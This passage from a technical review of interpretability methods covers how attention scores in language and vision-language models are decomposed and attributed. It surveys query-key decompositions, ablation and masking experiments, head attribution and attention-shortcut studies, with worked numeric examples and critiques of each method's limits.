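Autoencoders are expensive to train and leave errors. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) instead take the components from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes the query-key matrix as

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, (x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j) .$$

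Each term pairs one query-side direction $u_k$ with one key-side direction $v_k$. The method needs no training, and the terms again add up exactly to the unscaled score. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms.

Franco and Crovella remove the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, which they treat as noise. On 256 Alice-and-Bob prompts, where the model has to supply the right name, this usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The number of terms seems to depend on what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used a single term, while a head that detects repeated tokens, which requires comparing many properties, used a broad set.

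The researchers then traced which earlier heads had written along the selected directions. The heads connected by the most frequent edges had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Removing the traced signals usually reduced the model's preference for the right name, and amplifying them increased it, although the edits hardly changed the residual stream. These results support the traced connections, but the study covers one small model and one task, leaves out the MLPs, and only traces heads that give more than half of their attention to one token.

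Its successor is ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested on models including GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. A component in ACC++ is the part of one earlier head's or MLP's output that lies along one singular direction. The method also explains the attention weight after the softmax, which Franco and Crovella's version does not. It works as follows:

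- It picks a head and a pair of tokens between which the head attends strongly.
- It estimates each component's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients.
- It removes the components in order of that estimate, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.
- It repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote the removed components.

Like its predecessor, ACC++ requires no training and runs the model only once. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, its circuits had 87 nodes and 215 edges on average, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an intermediate version of the method that used a linear approximation of the softmax.

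Unlike autoencoder features, singular directions have no built-in tendency to be interpretable. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each component and another judge whether the description fitted. By their criterion, 63% of components were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a description only had to fit the component's strongest examples significantly more often than random text. The largest model had the lowest share, which is not encouraging for VLMs, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

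The circuits also show that a head can attend to the right token for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, when the right name came second, one Name Mover head attended to it partly through a signal for "second item in a parallel pair". When the name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

### Contrasting queries and keys that match

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. They collect keys that match the query in this property and keys that don't, keep other factors as similar as possible, and compute

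$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big] .$$

A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in query space and key space that encode the property. These directions span small subspaces, which are the components, and the number of large singular values gives their dimension. The method requires no training, but someone has to know which property to look for and construct the examples.

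The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in Llama attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories they tested took up a single dimension. Swapping the category components of two keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so other properties must also have affected the scores.

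In a second task, the prompt places nine items in boxes and asks which box contains the jam. The heads used both the item's position in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Editing either shifted some of the attention, and editing both shifted most of it. Lee and colleagues also divide each attention score into parts due to position and identity, plus a remainder. The remainder is useful because it shows how much of the score position and identity don't explain.

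In small attention heads that the researchers trained, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it didn't, the properties shared dimensions and the method could not separate them cleanly.

### Why one score doesn't explain the attention pattern

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For any two positions $j$ and $u$,

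$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{iu}} = s_{ij} - s_{iu} .$$

In the two-option example, scores of 0 for "A" and 2 for "B" give weights of 0.119 and 0.881, and so do scores of −2 and 0. In the second case, the pairs for "B" add up to zero, so listing them doesn't explain why the head gives "B" 88% of its attention. The head favors "B" because the pairs for "A" add up to −2, which suppresses "A".

With two options, A and B, one can explain the difference between their scores, $q_i^\top (k_B - k_A)/\sqrt{d_h}$, which splits into pairs just as exactly as a single score does. Taking the difference also removes terms that raise all scores equally. For example, a query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score (apart from normalisation and position encoding). Such a term may rank near the top of the list for a single score but have no effect on where the head attends.

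The comparison is harder with an image because each token competes with many others. A score of 2 gives a token 88% of the attention if its only competitor has a score of 0. In an image with 256 tokens, if the other 255 all have scores of 0, the same score gives it only 2.8%, and it would need a score of about 5.5 to get half. If the other 255 scores then rise by 1 each, the token's weight drops from 2.8% to 1.1%, even though none of its own query-key pairs has changed and no single competitor stands out as the cause.

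Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method gives attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. ACC++ handles this better because it scores the weight itself, so a component that adds 2 to the scores of both options gets no credit, since it leaves the weights unchanged. ACC++ also accounts for the keys at all competing positions, not just the attended one. Repeated removal also helps with saturation. If two components each add 6 to the score of "B", removing one leaves its weight at 99.8%, so the procedure goes on to remove the other. However, the result depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues set with a heuristic.

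### Errors and position encoding

An autoencoder's errors affect a score twice, once through the query and once through the key. If the features account for 90% of each side's contribution, the feature pairs account for about 81% of the score ($0.9 \times 0.9$), and the rest is in uninterpretable terms. Singular vectors avoid reconstruction errors, but the components they produce may have no clear meaning.

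Position encoding is a separate problem. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} ,$$

where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. The score still splits exactly for any given pair of positions, but two features can attract each other at one distance and not at another. A single number for how strongly "mug" interacts with "drink" would therefore be incomplete.

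Franco and colleagues show that applying the rotation to the token vectors first allows the same matrix $\Omega$ to be used at every distance. This requires query and key matrices of full rank, which they checked for their models. Rotating first simplifies the calculation, but the dependence on position remains because the same content has a different transformed vector at each position.

### What changes in a vision-language model

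Images further complicate the role of position. Gemma 3's decoder numbers image tokens row by row, so in the 16 by 16 grid, the token directly below a given token is 16 places later in the sequence, while the token to its right is one place later. Decoders such as Qwen2-VL's encode rows and columns separately, so the interaction between two features depends on both the row offset and the column offset. To find out whether a head attended to the mug because of its content or its location, a researcher has to vary the two independently.

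In many decoders, including Gemma 3's, several heads also share the same keys, but each computes its own queries. QK attributions can still differ between these heads. However, editing a feature in a shared key changes the scores of every head in the group, so the experiment no longer tests one head. Editing the query, as in the banana experiment, avoids this.

Image tokens in Gemma 3 attend to each other in both directions, so there are more attention scores to explain. With 256 image tokens, each head computes 65,536 scores within the image at every layer, about twice as many as it would if tokens could attend only to earlier ones.

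The most important complication for image-token attribution is that the query itself may contain image content. QK attributions name features, so a further step has to connect those features to image tokens. Write $c_{p \to i}$ for the content that earlier heads carried from image token $p$ to position $i$. With the earlier attention weights held fixed, its contribution to a later score is

$$s_{ij}^{(p)} = \frac{c_{p \to i}^\top\, \Omega\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

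If the arrow's content adds 2 to the score of "B" in this way, the formula correctly attributes the 2 to the arrow. But the amount of content moved also depended on the earlier attention weights. If the arrow instead made an earlier head attend to the mug, the formula attributes the contribution to the mug and misses the arrow's effect at that earlier layer. The analysis therefore has to explain each earlier head's attention as well, and it cannot continue exactly through an MLP.

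ACC++ has the right structure for this, because it explains heads recursively and could in principle trace them back to the image tokens. But it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so some routes would end before they reached the image. The autoencoders that Damianos and colleagues trained for Gemma 3 4B reconstruct MLP outputs, not the full residual stream, so they wouldn't be enough for Kamath and colleagues' method.

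### The closest evidence from images

The decompositions described so far come from text. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) studied queries and keys in eight vision encoders, which take an image but generate no text. They asked how an encoder distinguishes two objects of the same kind, such as two zebras. They compared pairs of patches from the same animal with pairs from different animals, matching the distance and direction between the patches so that proximity couldn't reveal which pairs came from the same animal.

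In all eight encoders, comparisons based on queries, keys or attention separated the objects better than those based on values or the residual stream. For SigLIP on COCO photographs, the AUC was 0.702 for attention, 0.584 for values and 0.562 for the residual stream. Values were better for identifying the category. So information about *which* zebra a patch belongs to may affect where a head attends without being prominent in what it copies, and an attribution method that follows only values could miss it.

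The study also splits attention scores into parts. The researchers averaged the keys at each grid position over many images and fitted a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$ to the result. For a selected head in DINOv2, this function captured 91% of the variation in the average keys. The unscaled score is then

$$q_i^\top k_j = q_i^\top b_0 + F_i(r_j, c_j) + q_i^\top \rho_j .$$

The constant part of the keys, $b_0$, cancels in the softmax. $F_i$ gives how strongly the query weights each location, and $\rho_j$ is the part of the key that the spatial function leaves out, including the content of the particular image. The centre of attention predicted from $F_i$ alone explained 62% of the variation in the actual centre.

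To test whether this part of the query controls attention, the researchers replaced the spatial preference of a patch on one person with that of a patch on another. The head's attention moved towards the second person, and the prediction explained 82% of the variation in the shift over 215 scenes. Equally large random edits that preserved the spatial preference had little effect. This is good causal evidence for one head, but later heads still favoured the original person. The swap also worked in SigLIP, the family that Gemma 3's encoder belongs to, but the predicted destination didn't account for the movement there. Because these encoders don't answer questions, the results can't show whether such a shift would change an answer.

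Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, studied generative VLMs but divided attention by modality, not by feature. In PaliGemma2-10B, image tokens gave an average attention of 0.0605 to each text token and only 0.0005 to each image token, but because the image has 1,024 tokens, it still received about half of their attention. Text tokens gave each image token only 0.000255 on average, but gave the whole image about 26% of their attention. These values look like softmax weights, although the researchers call them attention scores. The labels for PaliGemma-3B must contain a mistake, since an average of 0.042 over 1,024 image tokens would add up to far more than one. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention from image to text is zero, likely because image tokens can't attend to text that comes after them, but the researchers interpret this as a sign of poor integration.

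Shanbhag and colleagues also replaced some of PaliGemma-3B's image tokens with the most similar text tokens at the decoder's input, and attention to those positions rose. They suggest that text tokens attract more attention because they need more processing. But a text token's key may simply match the decoder's queries better, regardless of the token's meaning. Splitting the scores into feature pairs could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the increase came from specific content or a general bias toward text.

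## Changing the image evidence and measuring the answer

Instead of tracing how the arrow on the desk photograph affected the answer, a researcher can erase it and ask the question again. Let $F$ be the chosen output, such as the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". The effect of a part $R$ of the image is then

$$E(R) = F(x) - F(x_{R \to b}),$$

where $x_{R \to b}$ is the same input with some other content $b$ in place of $R$. The model computes everything again for the changed input, including all the attention weights. $E(R)$ therefore includes the value path, the query-key path and the interaction between them in every layer, and nobody has to decide how to divide a softmax or a product. In the two-option example, removal gave the full effect, which most of the attribution rules missed.

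The disadvantage of $E(R)$ is that it doesn't identify the route by which image tokens affect the answer. Suppose that removing the mug's tokens lowers the logit for "B" by 3. Attention heads may have copied the mug's content to the final position, or the content may have changed the keys at option B so that a later head attended to the letter. The measured effect is 3 in both cases.

An effect of zero is also ambiguous, because erasing part of an image measures only whether the answer depends on that part when the rest is present. If the mug and the arrow are each enough for the answer "B", erasing either one alone changes nothing, even if the model used both.

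The crudest version of the experiment replaces the whole image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports that doing so lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 on general-domain tasks. This small drop suggests that many of the correct medical answers didn't require the right image. But accuracy is a total, so answers that changed from right to wrong can be offset by others that changed from wrong to right.

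### What to remove and what to put in its place

Researchers can intervene at several points, and each leaves different information in the model:

- Editing the pixels removes the evidence before the encoder can spread it to other patches. The edit can change every image token, including those far from the edited region.
- Replacing image tokens at the decoder's input leaves the other tokens exactly as they were, with any information about the removed region that the encoder already copied into them.
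- Replacing the image keys and values in selected heads only stops those heads from reading the image. All other heads read it as usual.

The replacement also matters, because it can add new evidence while removing the old. The model may respond to a black rectangle itself, and noise has the same problem. An average image token has a more normal size than a vector of zeros, but it doesn't correspond to any real picture.

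A matched image avoids some of this. The NOTICE method (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) swaps in a real image that differs in the relevant meaning, so the input stays natural. The medical scans with and without a contrast agent work similarly. However, a matched image also narrows the question. Replacing the mug with a glass tests whether the model distinguishes a mug from a glass, and the answer might stay "B" because both hold drinks.

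### How masking a token redistributes attention

Masking a token seems to avoid the choice of a replacement, but the token's share of the attention goes to the others. If a head at position $i$ gave token $j$ the weight $A_{ij}$, the softmax multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1 - A_{ij})$. With $\bar v_i$ for the weighted average of the values before masking, the head's output changes by exactly

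$$\Delta o_i = -\frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}}\; W_O\,(v_j - \bar v_i) .$$

A value-path method credits the token with $A_{ij} W_O v_j$. The effect of masking the token depends instead on how its value differs from the average, so masking doesn't change the head's output if the two are equal.

Masking an attention sink can have a large effect on the output even when the sink contributes no content. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, 0.2 to the mug and 0.2 to an empty part of the desk. The mug would add 5 logits at full weight and the desk adds nothing, so the head adds 1 logit. Masking the sink raises the mug's weight to 0.5, and the head then adds 2.5 logits. The sink's measured effect is therefore −1.5 logits.

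That correctly describes what would happen if the head couldn't attend to the sink, but it is misleading about what the sink's content contributed. Setting only the value to zero and keeping the attention weights would isolate the content, but it would also exclude the query-key path. Replacing both the key and the value with averages is a compromise in which the position still competes for attention normally.

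### Removing the tokens over an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, used removal to find where LLaVA stores information about an object. They chose photographs with a single object of a given kind, covering about 2–4% of the image, and kept only those where the model identified the object in the original image but failed when noise covered it.

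They then replaced image tokens with the average token from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, without changing the pixels. The table shows the percentage of correct identifications that LLaVA 1.5 lost when it described the image, answered whether the object was present, or answered an open question such as "What is on the bed?".

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
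|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| Highest integrated gradients (40) | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Unusually large norm (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The object's location predicted the important tokens better than integrated gradients did. This is partly because the researchers computed the gradients for the yes/no question and reused them for the other two tests, but location also did better on the yes/no question.

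Neo and colleagues chose these photographs because the model failed on all of them when the object's pixels were covered. Replacing the object's own tokens caused far fewer failures. In many cases, the adjacent tokens evidently contained enough information for the model to recognise the object, so a map that highlights only the squares over the object can miss part of the evidence.

The sample seems to be small. The filtered dataset has 4,318 images, but the LLaVA 1.5 percentages for descriptions all match fractions with a denominator of 39 or 41. LLaVA-Phi, which the researchers apparently tested on more images, gave the same ordering of object, gradient-based and random tokens. A more basic limitation is that the researchers selected photographs where the object's pixels were decisive, so the results can't show how often a VLM infers an object from its surroundings.

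### Why removing one head at a time fails

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and looked for the attention heads that bring this information into the text. To block a head, they replaced its image keys and values with averages from 100 photographs and recomputed its attention.

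Blocking heads one at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of the cases. The researchers suspect that several heads carry the same information and that others compensate when one is blocked.

Their solution, head attribution, blocks a random 75% of the heads at once and repeats this 10,000 times for each photograph. Let $x_h$ be 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and rescale the answer's logit so that it is 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all of them blocked. A regression then predicts the logit from the combination:

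$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h .$$

The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution. The regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average in every model when tested on combinations not used to fit it, which is surprisingly good for a formula without interactions between heads. The method takes about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

To see why the regression detects redundant heads, suppose that two heads provide the same information and either one is enough. Blocking only one has no effect. But when 75% of the heads are blocked, the other head is missing in 75% of the runs. Each head makes the full difference in those runs, so it gets a coefficient of 0.75 (ignoring the regularisation that Kim and colleagues add).

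Head attribution may understate an attention shortcut that depends on a pair of heads. Suppose, in the same calculation, that one head brings the arrow's content to the final position and a second head needs that content to find the mug. Blocking either head alone removes the whole effect, but the regression gives each only 0.25 because the other is intact in only a quarter of the runs.

Kim and colleagues tested their ranking by blocking every head and restoring the heads in order of their coefficients. Their ranking recovered 80% of the logit with fewer heads than rankings by attention weight or single-head removal did. They had to block many more heads to push the logit below 20% than they had to restore to recover 80%, and this gap grew with model size. Both results are consistent with the models having redundant heads.

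The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much a head attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, for instance, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. A high attention weight is therefore poor evidence that a head is important.

Head attribution still doesn't show where a softmax turned image information into a choice, because it can only block a head from reading the *image*. If a late head reads only the option letters, blocking its image keys and values has no effect, even if its attention pattern determines the answer. The method instead attributes the answer to the earlier head that brought the image content into the text.

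### Background tokens

Kim and colleagues also applied the regression to the image tokens of LLaVA models, keeping only the heads and text positions that had mattered. Most of the important tokens were on the main object, though only a sparse subset of the object's tokens contributed. A few background tokens also contributed.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these token coefficients had a correlation of 0.70 with attention weights, after the researchers had weighted each head's attention by its coefficient and each text position by its measured effect. The attention maps therefore already included the results of many ablations, so the 0.70 isn't directly comparable to the much weaker result for heads. A plain average over heads would probably correlate less well.

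The background result seems to conflict with Neo and colleagues, who found that replacing the tokens with unusually large norms, which often lie in the background, changed little. Redundancy could explain both results. Neo and colleagues replaced about three such tokens and left the object's tokens intact. Kim and colleagues removed three quarters of the image tokens at a time, often including much of the object, so a background token with a rough copy of the object's information would become useful.

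Information at a background token can also go unused. When Neo and colleagues decoded the vectors at background positions into words, they sometimes found numbers that could have been object counts. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description.

### Predicting removal effects from attention weights

Removing many regions separately is slow for a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, therefore train a small estimator to predict what removal would show. Their method, vStream, works as follows:

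- It groups the image tokens into regions, typically 16 to 128 of them, using features from DINOv3, a separate vision model.
- For each of 2,000 training examples, it masks 32 random combinations of regions in all heads and measures how the log-probability of the text changes.
- For every head $h$ and region $k$, it averages the attention weights from the words of a reasoning step to the region, which gives $a_{h,k}$.
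- It learns one weight $w_h$ per head, so that $\sum_h w_h\, a_{h,k}$ predicts the effect of removing region $k$.

Training the estimator takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. After that, it needs only the attention weights that the model computes anyway. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.60 seconds for AttnLRP.

Across four models, the estimator's predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the measured effects. AttnLRP scored almost the same (0.69 to 0.71), and plain attention averaged over all heads scored 0.40 to 0.41. Random scores reached about 0.30 instead of the expected average of zero, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. Still, the improvement over plain attention suggests that attention weights contain useful information once the estimator has learned which heads to use.

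The comparison favours vStream somewhat because the tests use the same masking operation that it learned to predict. When vStream's estimator was trained on one kind of task, such as mathematics, it scored 0.70 to 0.74 on that kind but only 0.53 to 0.65 on the others.

The estimator's training targets include effects along the query-key path, because masking lets attention change. But its inputs record only how much attention each region received from the words the model is writing. If two regions receive the same attention from every head, they get the same score, whatever their content. And if the arrow acted earlier, when the words of the question attended to it, the words of the answer may hardly attend to it, and the estimator would then assign most of the effect to the mug. It can learn that certain heads' attention usually accompanies a large effect, but it can't determine how the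 effect came about.

Kang and colleagues also used the estimator to study failed reasoning. The attributions moved between regions more in unsuccessful chains than in successful ones, which they interpret as unstable use of the image. However, they had trained the estimator only on correct answers, and its accuracy dropped after about 20% of an unsuccessful chain. Some of the measured movement may therefore be estimation error.

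### Testing attribution maps on chest X-rays

Removal can also provide the reference against which to test other methods. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used it to check that the evidence marked by experts had in fact mattered to the model. They started with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormal findings, and asked whether there was evidence of each finding. They kept a question for a particular model only if it passed three checks:

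- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repainted the inside of the box without the finding.
- Its answer stayed the same when RadEdit edited everything outside the box instead.

Gemma 3 4B answered 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3.0% met all three conditions. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to say "yes" could do well without using the evidence. Any study that treats the experts' boxes as the model's evidence would include many such cases.

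The final set had 1,880 cases with a direct answer and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. It covered six models: two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and two versions of the medical model MedGemma. Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods by converting each map to boxes and measuring the overlap with the expert's boxes (intersection over union, where 100 is a perfect match). These are some of the results for direct answers, averaged over the models:

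| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Covering patches one at a time (occlusion) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The score for gradient-weighted attention overstates how precisely it located the evidence. Its boxes contained almost 100% of the marked evidence on all three datasets, but on ImaGenome only 39% of the boxes' area was evidence. Those boxes probably covered nearly the whole X-ray.

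MedFocus is the researchers' own removal method. It finds anatomical regions such as the left lung, blacks out the box around each one, and adds up the drops in log-probability for the words of the original answer. It reports the region, or predefined group of regions, with the largest total drop. If no removal has a large enough effect, it returns the whole image.

Part of MedFocus's lead comes from how the comparison turns maps into boxes. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each method on separate questions, the average overlap rose from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. MedFocus still led with 37.9. It also chooses from a short list of regions, which is easier than finding evidence anywhere in the image. The list comes from ImaGenome, one of the test datasets, which may help explain why MedFocus's lead was large there and small on VinDR-CXR.

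Surprisingly, MedFocus scored higher with black boxes (37.9) than when RadEdit realistically repainted the same boxes (32.3), even though the benchmark itself relies on RadEdit. Blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere lowered the answer's probability much less, which suggests that the model was not just reacting to the rectangle.

MedFocus fell back on the whole image less often when the models reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the models use anatomical evidence more consistently. But MedFocus adds up the drops over every word, so the total for a long explanation can pass a fixed threshold more easily than the total for "yes", even if the model doesn't rely on the image any more than before.

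The benchmark is also of little use for studying attention shortcuts, because its third check excludes many cases that involve them. If the answer depended on an arrow outside the box, a background edit that erased the arrow could change the answer, and the check would then exclude the case. Xiong and colleagues note that the benchmark may also miss global cues, such as the size of the heart relative to the chest. Their results are good evidence that existing maps often fail to locate a region the model needs, but they don't show whether the query-key path was responsible.

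### Comparing chosen heads with random heads

Any intervention can do general damage, so a drop in performance means little without a control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied this problem in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* for heads selected for attending to the relevant part of an image. They chose sets of 100 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways and compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer.

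One experiment blocked a set of attention heads from attending to the image while the model answered a four-option question about what a picture showed. The set's score was the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall for an unrelated picture. The two best sets, chosen by the attention from the words in requests such as "Find the truck.", scored 0.116 and 0.126. For each of these, 250 random sets averaged about zero. The 100 heads that attended most to images in general scored −0.002, which supports Kim and colleagues' finding that attention to the image is a poor measure of a head's importance.

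Another experiment forced the heads to attend to one picture in a two-by-two grid and compared the effect of choosing the correct picture with the effect of choosing a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads clearly did better than its random counterparts. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so the result of a comparison with just one of them depends heavily on which one is chosen.

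*Gaze Heads* compared its selected heads with only one random set, so its high success rate in steering answers is weak evidence that those heads are special. Kadir and Sonntag used the same very strong intervention, which adds 10,000 to attention scores or subtracts 10,000 from them. A pilot suggests that some of the selected sets may differ from random ones when the steering is weaker.

In the first experiment, blocking one of the two best sets of heads only at the question and option words had about the same effect as blocking it everywhere (0.140 against 0.126). Blocking it only at the final position had no effect. This suggests that the image content had to reach the question or the options first, where it could affect either the values or the keys that later heads use.

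Kim and colleagues found that in their naming task, almost all of the important image information instead went directly to the final position and the words that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The tasks may account for the difference, because a multiple-choice question, unlike an open one, provides options to compare with the image.

### Passing a deletion test for the wrong reason

If deleting the tokens that the map ranked highest lowers the answer's probability much more than suitable controls do, the answer depended on those tokens. This deletion test doesn't check the map's explanation of why they mattered.

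Suppose a value-path map highlights the mug because several heads copy its content to the final position. That content raises "A" and "B" equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The mug matters only because other heads carry its content to option B, where it changes the keys and makes a later head attend to that option's letter. Removing the mug lowers "B" as the map predicts, so the map passes the removal test. But blocking the heads the map identifies would not change the answer.

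A correct map can also fail the test. If the arrow decided the answer but the mug alone would have been enough to produce it, removing the arrow barely changes the answer's probability. Removing both would reveal the redundancy, but a map that ranks the arrow first and the mug much lower would still score poorly.

Testing a claim about the route requires intervening on the route itself. If the claim is that the arrow changed a particular head's queries, a researcher can run the model without the arrow, record that head's queries, and insert them into the run with the arrow while leaving the head's keys and values unchanged. If erasing the arrow lowers the logit for "B" by 3 and inserting the queries lowers it by 2.5, most of the arrow's effect depended on that head's queries. If inserting them lowers it by only 0.2, the claim is probably wrong or other heads are compensating, and inserting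 the queries of several heads at once would help distinguish the two.

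## Which attention shortcuts vision-language models use

Some attribution methods miss cases where a VLM's answer depends on changes in where its heads attend. This would matter little if such cases were rare, but there doesn't seem to be a good estimate yet of how often they occur. The available evidence comes from a few settings in which researchers found heads that affect the answer and then examined what those heads attend to.

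### When a word turns attention away from the image

Suppose a model sees a picture of a blue strawberry and has to say what colour strawberries usually are. It should answer "red", but the strawberry in the picture is blue. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with 467 recoloured pictures of everyday objects. They asked Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), LLaVA-NeXT 7B and PaliGemma 2 (3B and 10B) what colour each object was "here" and what colour it "usually" is.

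The models scored 86–96% when the question was about the picture or when the picture showed the usual colour. They scored 17.7–55.7% when asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object. For the rest of the analysis, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

To find the heads responsible, they took each head's output at the final position in one run, inserted it into the other run, and measured how far the logit difference between the two colours moved. They selected heads more than two standard deviations from the mean on a combined score, which came to 2.5–4.8% of each model's heads. The same cut-off would select about 4.6% of any normal distribution, so this share is less informative than the ablation results. Each model had 8 to 24 heads that promoted the inserted answer. Setting their outputs to zero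 changed 68–96% of the "usually" answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge instead. But the result depends partly on the method used to select the heads. When they selected heads by changing the picture instead of the question, ablating the promoting heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B changed 40.6% of the "here" answers and only 1.4% of the "usually" answers. Evidently, some answers about the picture also depend on a small set of heads.

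The researchers also added up each originally selected head's attention weights from the final position to all image tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, this total was on average 0.19 to 0.24 higher for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma 2, 0.5 to 0.9 of the selected heads' attention went to the image for both questions, and the average difference was close to zero.

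The attention masks may explain why the models differ. If image tokens can't attend to the question, $\Delta v_j = 0$ for all of them, so a head at the final position can change what it copies from the image only by changing its attention weights. PaliGemma's image tokens can attend to the question, so their values may change with its wording, and a head can copy different content from the same position. This fits the researchers' description of the PaliGemma heads as working through changes in the representations they attend to.

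The attention shift in the other models still may not have caused the change of answer. Lietzow and colleagues replaced or zeroed whole head outputs, which combine attention weights and values, and the values at the text positions also differ between the two questions. The heads that opposed the inserted answer showed the same kind of shift, although ablating them changed at most 19.2% of the answers. So the study is good evidence that a few heads determine the outcome of this conflict, but weaker evidence that they do so by shifting attention.

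### Why frozen attribution misses the word "usually"

Suppose that the shift in attention is the cause, and take some invented numbers. One head reads from the strawberry in the picture, which would add 10 logits to "blue" at full weight, and from the word "strawberry", which would add 8 to "red". With "here" in the prompt, the head divides its attention equally between the two, and "blue" leads by $5 - 4 = 1$. With "usually", it moves 0.2 of its weight from the picture to the word, and "red" leads by $5.6 - 3 = 2.6$. Changing the wording moves the difference by 3.6 logits, entirely through the attention weights.

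For the "usually" question, frozen attribution assigns the word "strawberry" 5.6 logits in favour of "red" and the image 3 logits against it. These numbers are correct for the recorded weights. But the word "usually" gets no credit through this head, although the model would have answered "blue" without it. The image's contribution is also smaller than it was for the other question, and the attribution doesn't show that a word in the prompt reduced it. A reader might conclude that the model simply relies more on what it learned about strawberries than on the image.

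Replacing "usually" with "here" and rerunning the model would reveal the 3.6 logits. In this example, "usually" meets the working definition of an attention shortcut, even though the question requires the model to rely on it.

### Heads that select part of the image

A question can also direct a model's attention within the image. To find heads that respond this way, *Gaze Heads* used six-panel comic strips. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel and ranked its 1,152 heads by how much of their attention moved to that panel. In the top 100 heads, they then raised the attention scores of one panel's tokens and lowered those of the other panels' tokens. This intervention steered 83.1% of answers to the chosen panel.

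This edit tests the query-key path more directly than ablation does, because it changes only attention and leaves the picture and prompt the same. The success rate rose from 36% with five heads edited to a peak with 100, then fell. Editing all heads left the model unable to generate text.

The experiment compared these heads with only one random set, so it is unclear how special they are, but it shows that changing attention can be enough to determine which panel the model describes. The description still comes from the content of that panel, so a frozen graph for a question about the fourth panel should correctly attribute the description to that panel's tokens. It would leave out that the words "fourth panel" made the heads attend to those tokens.

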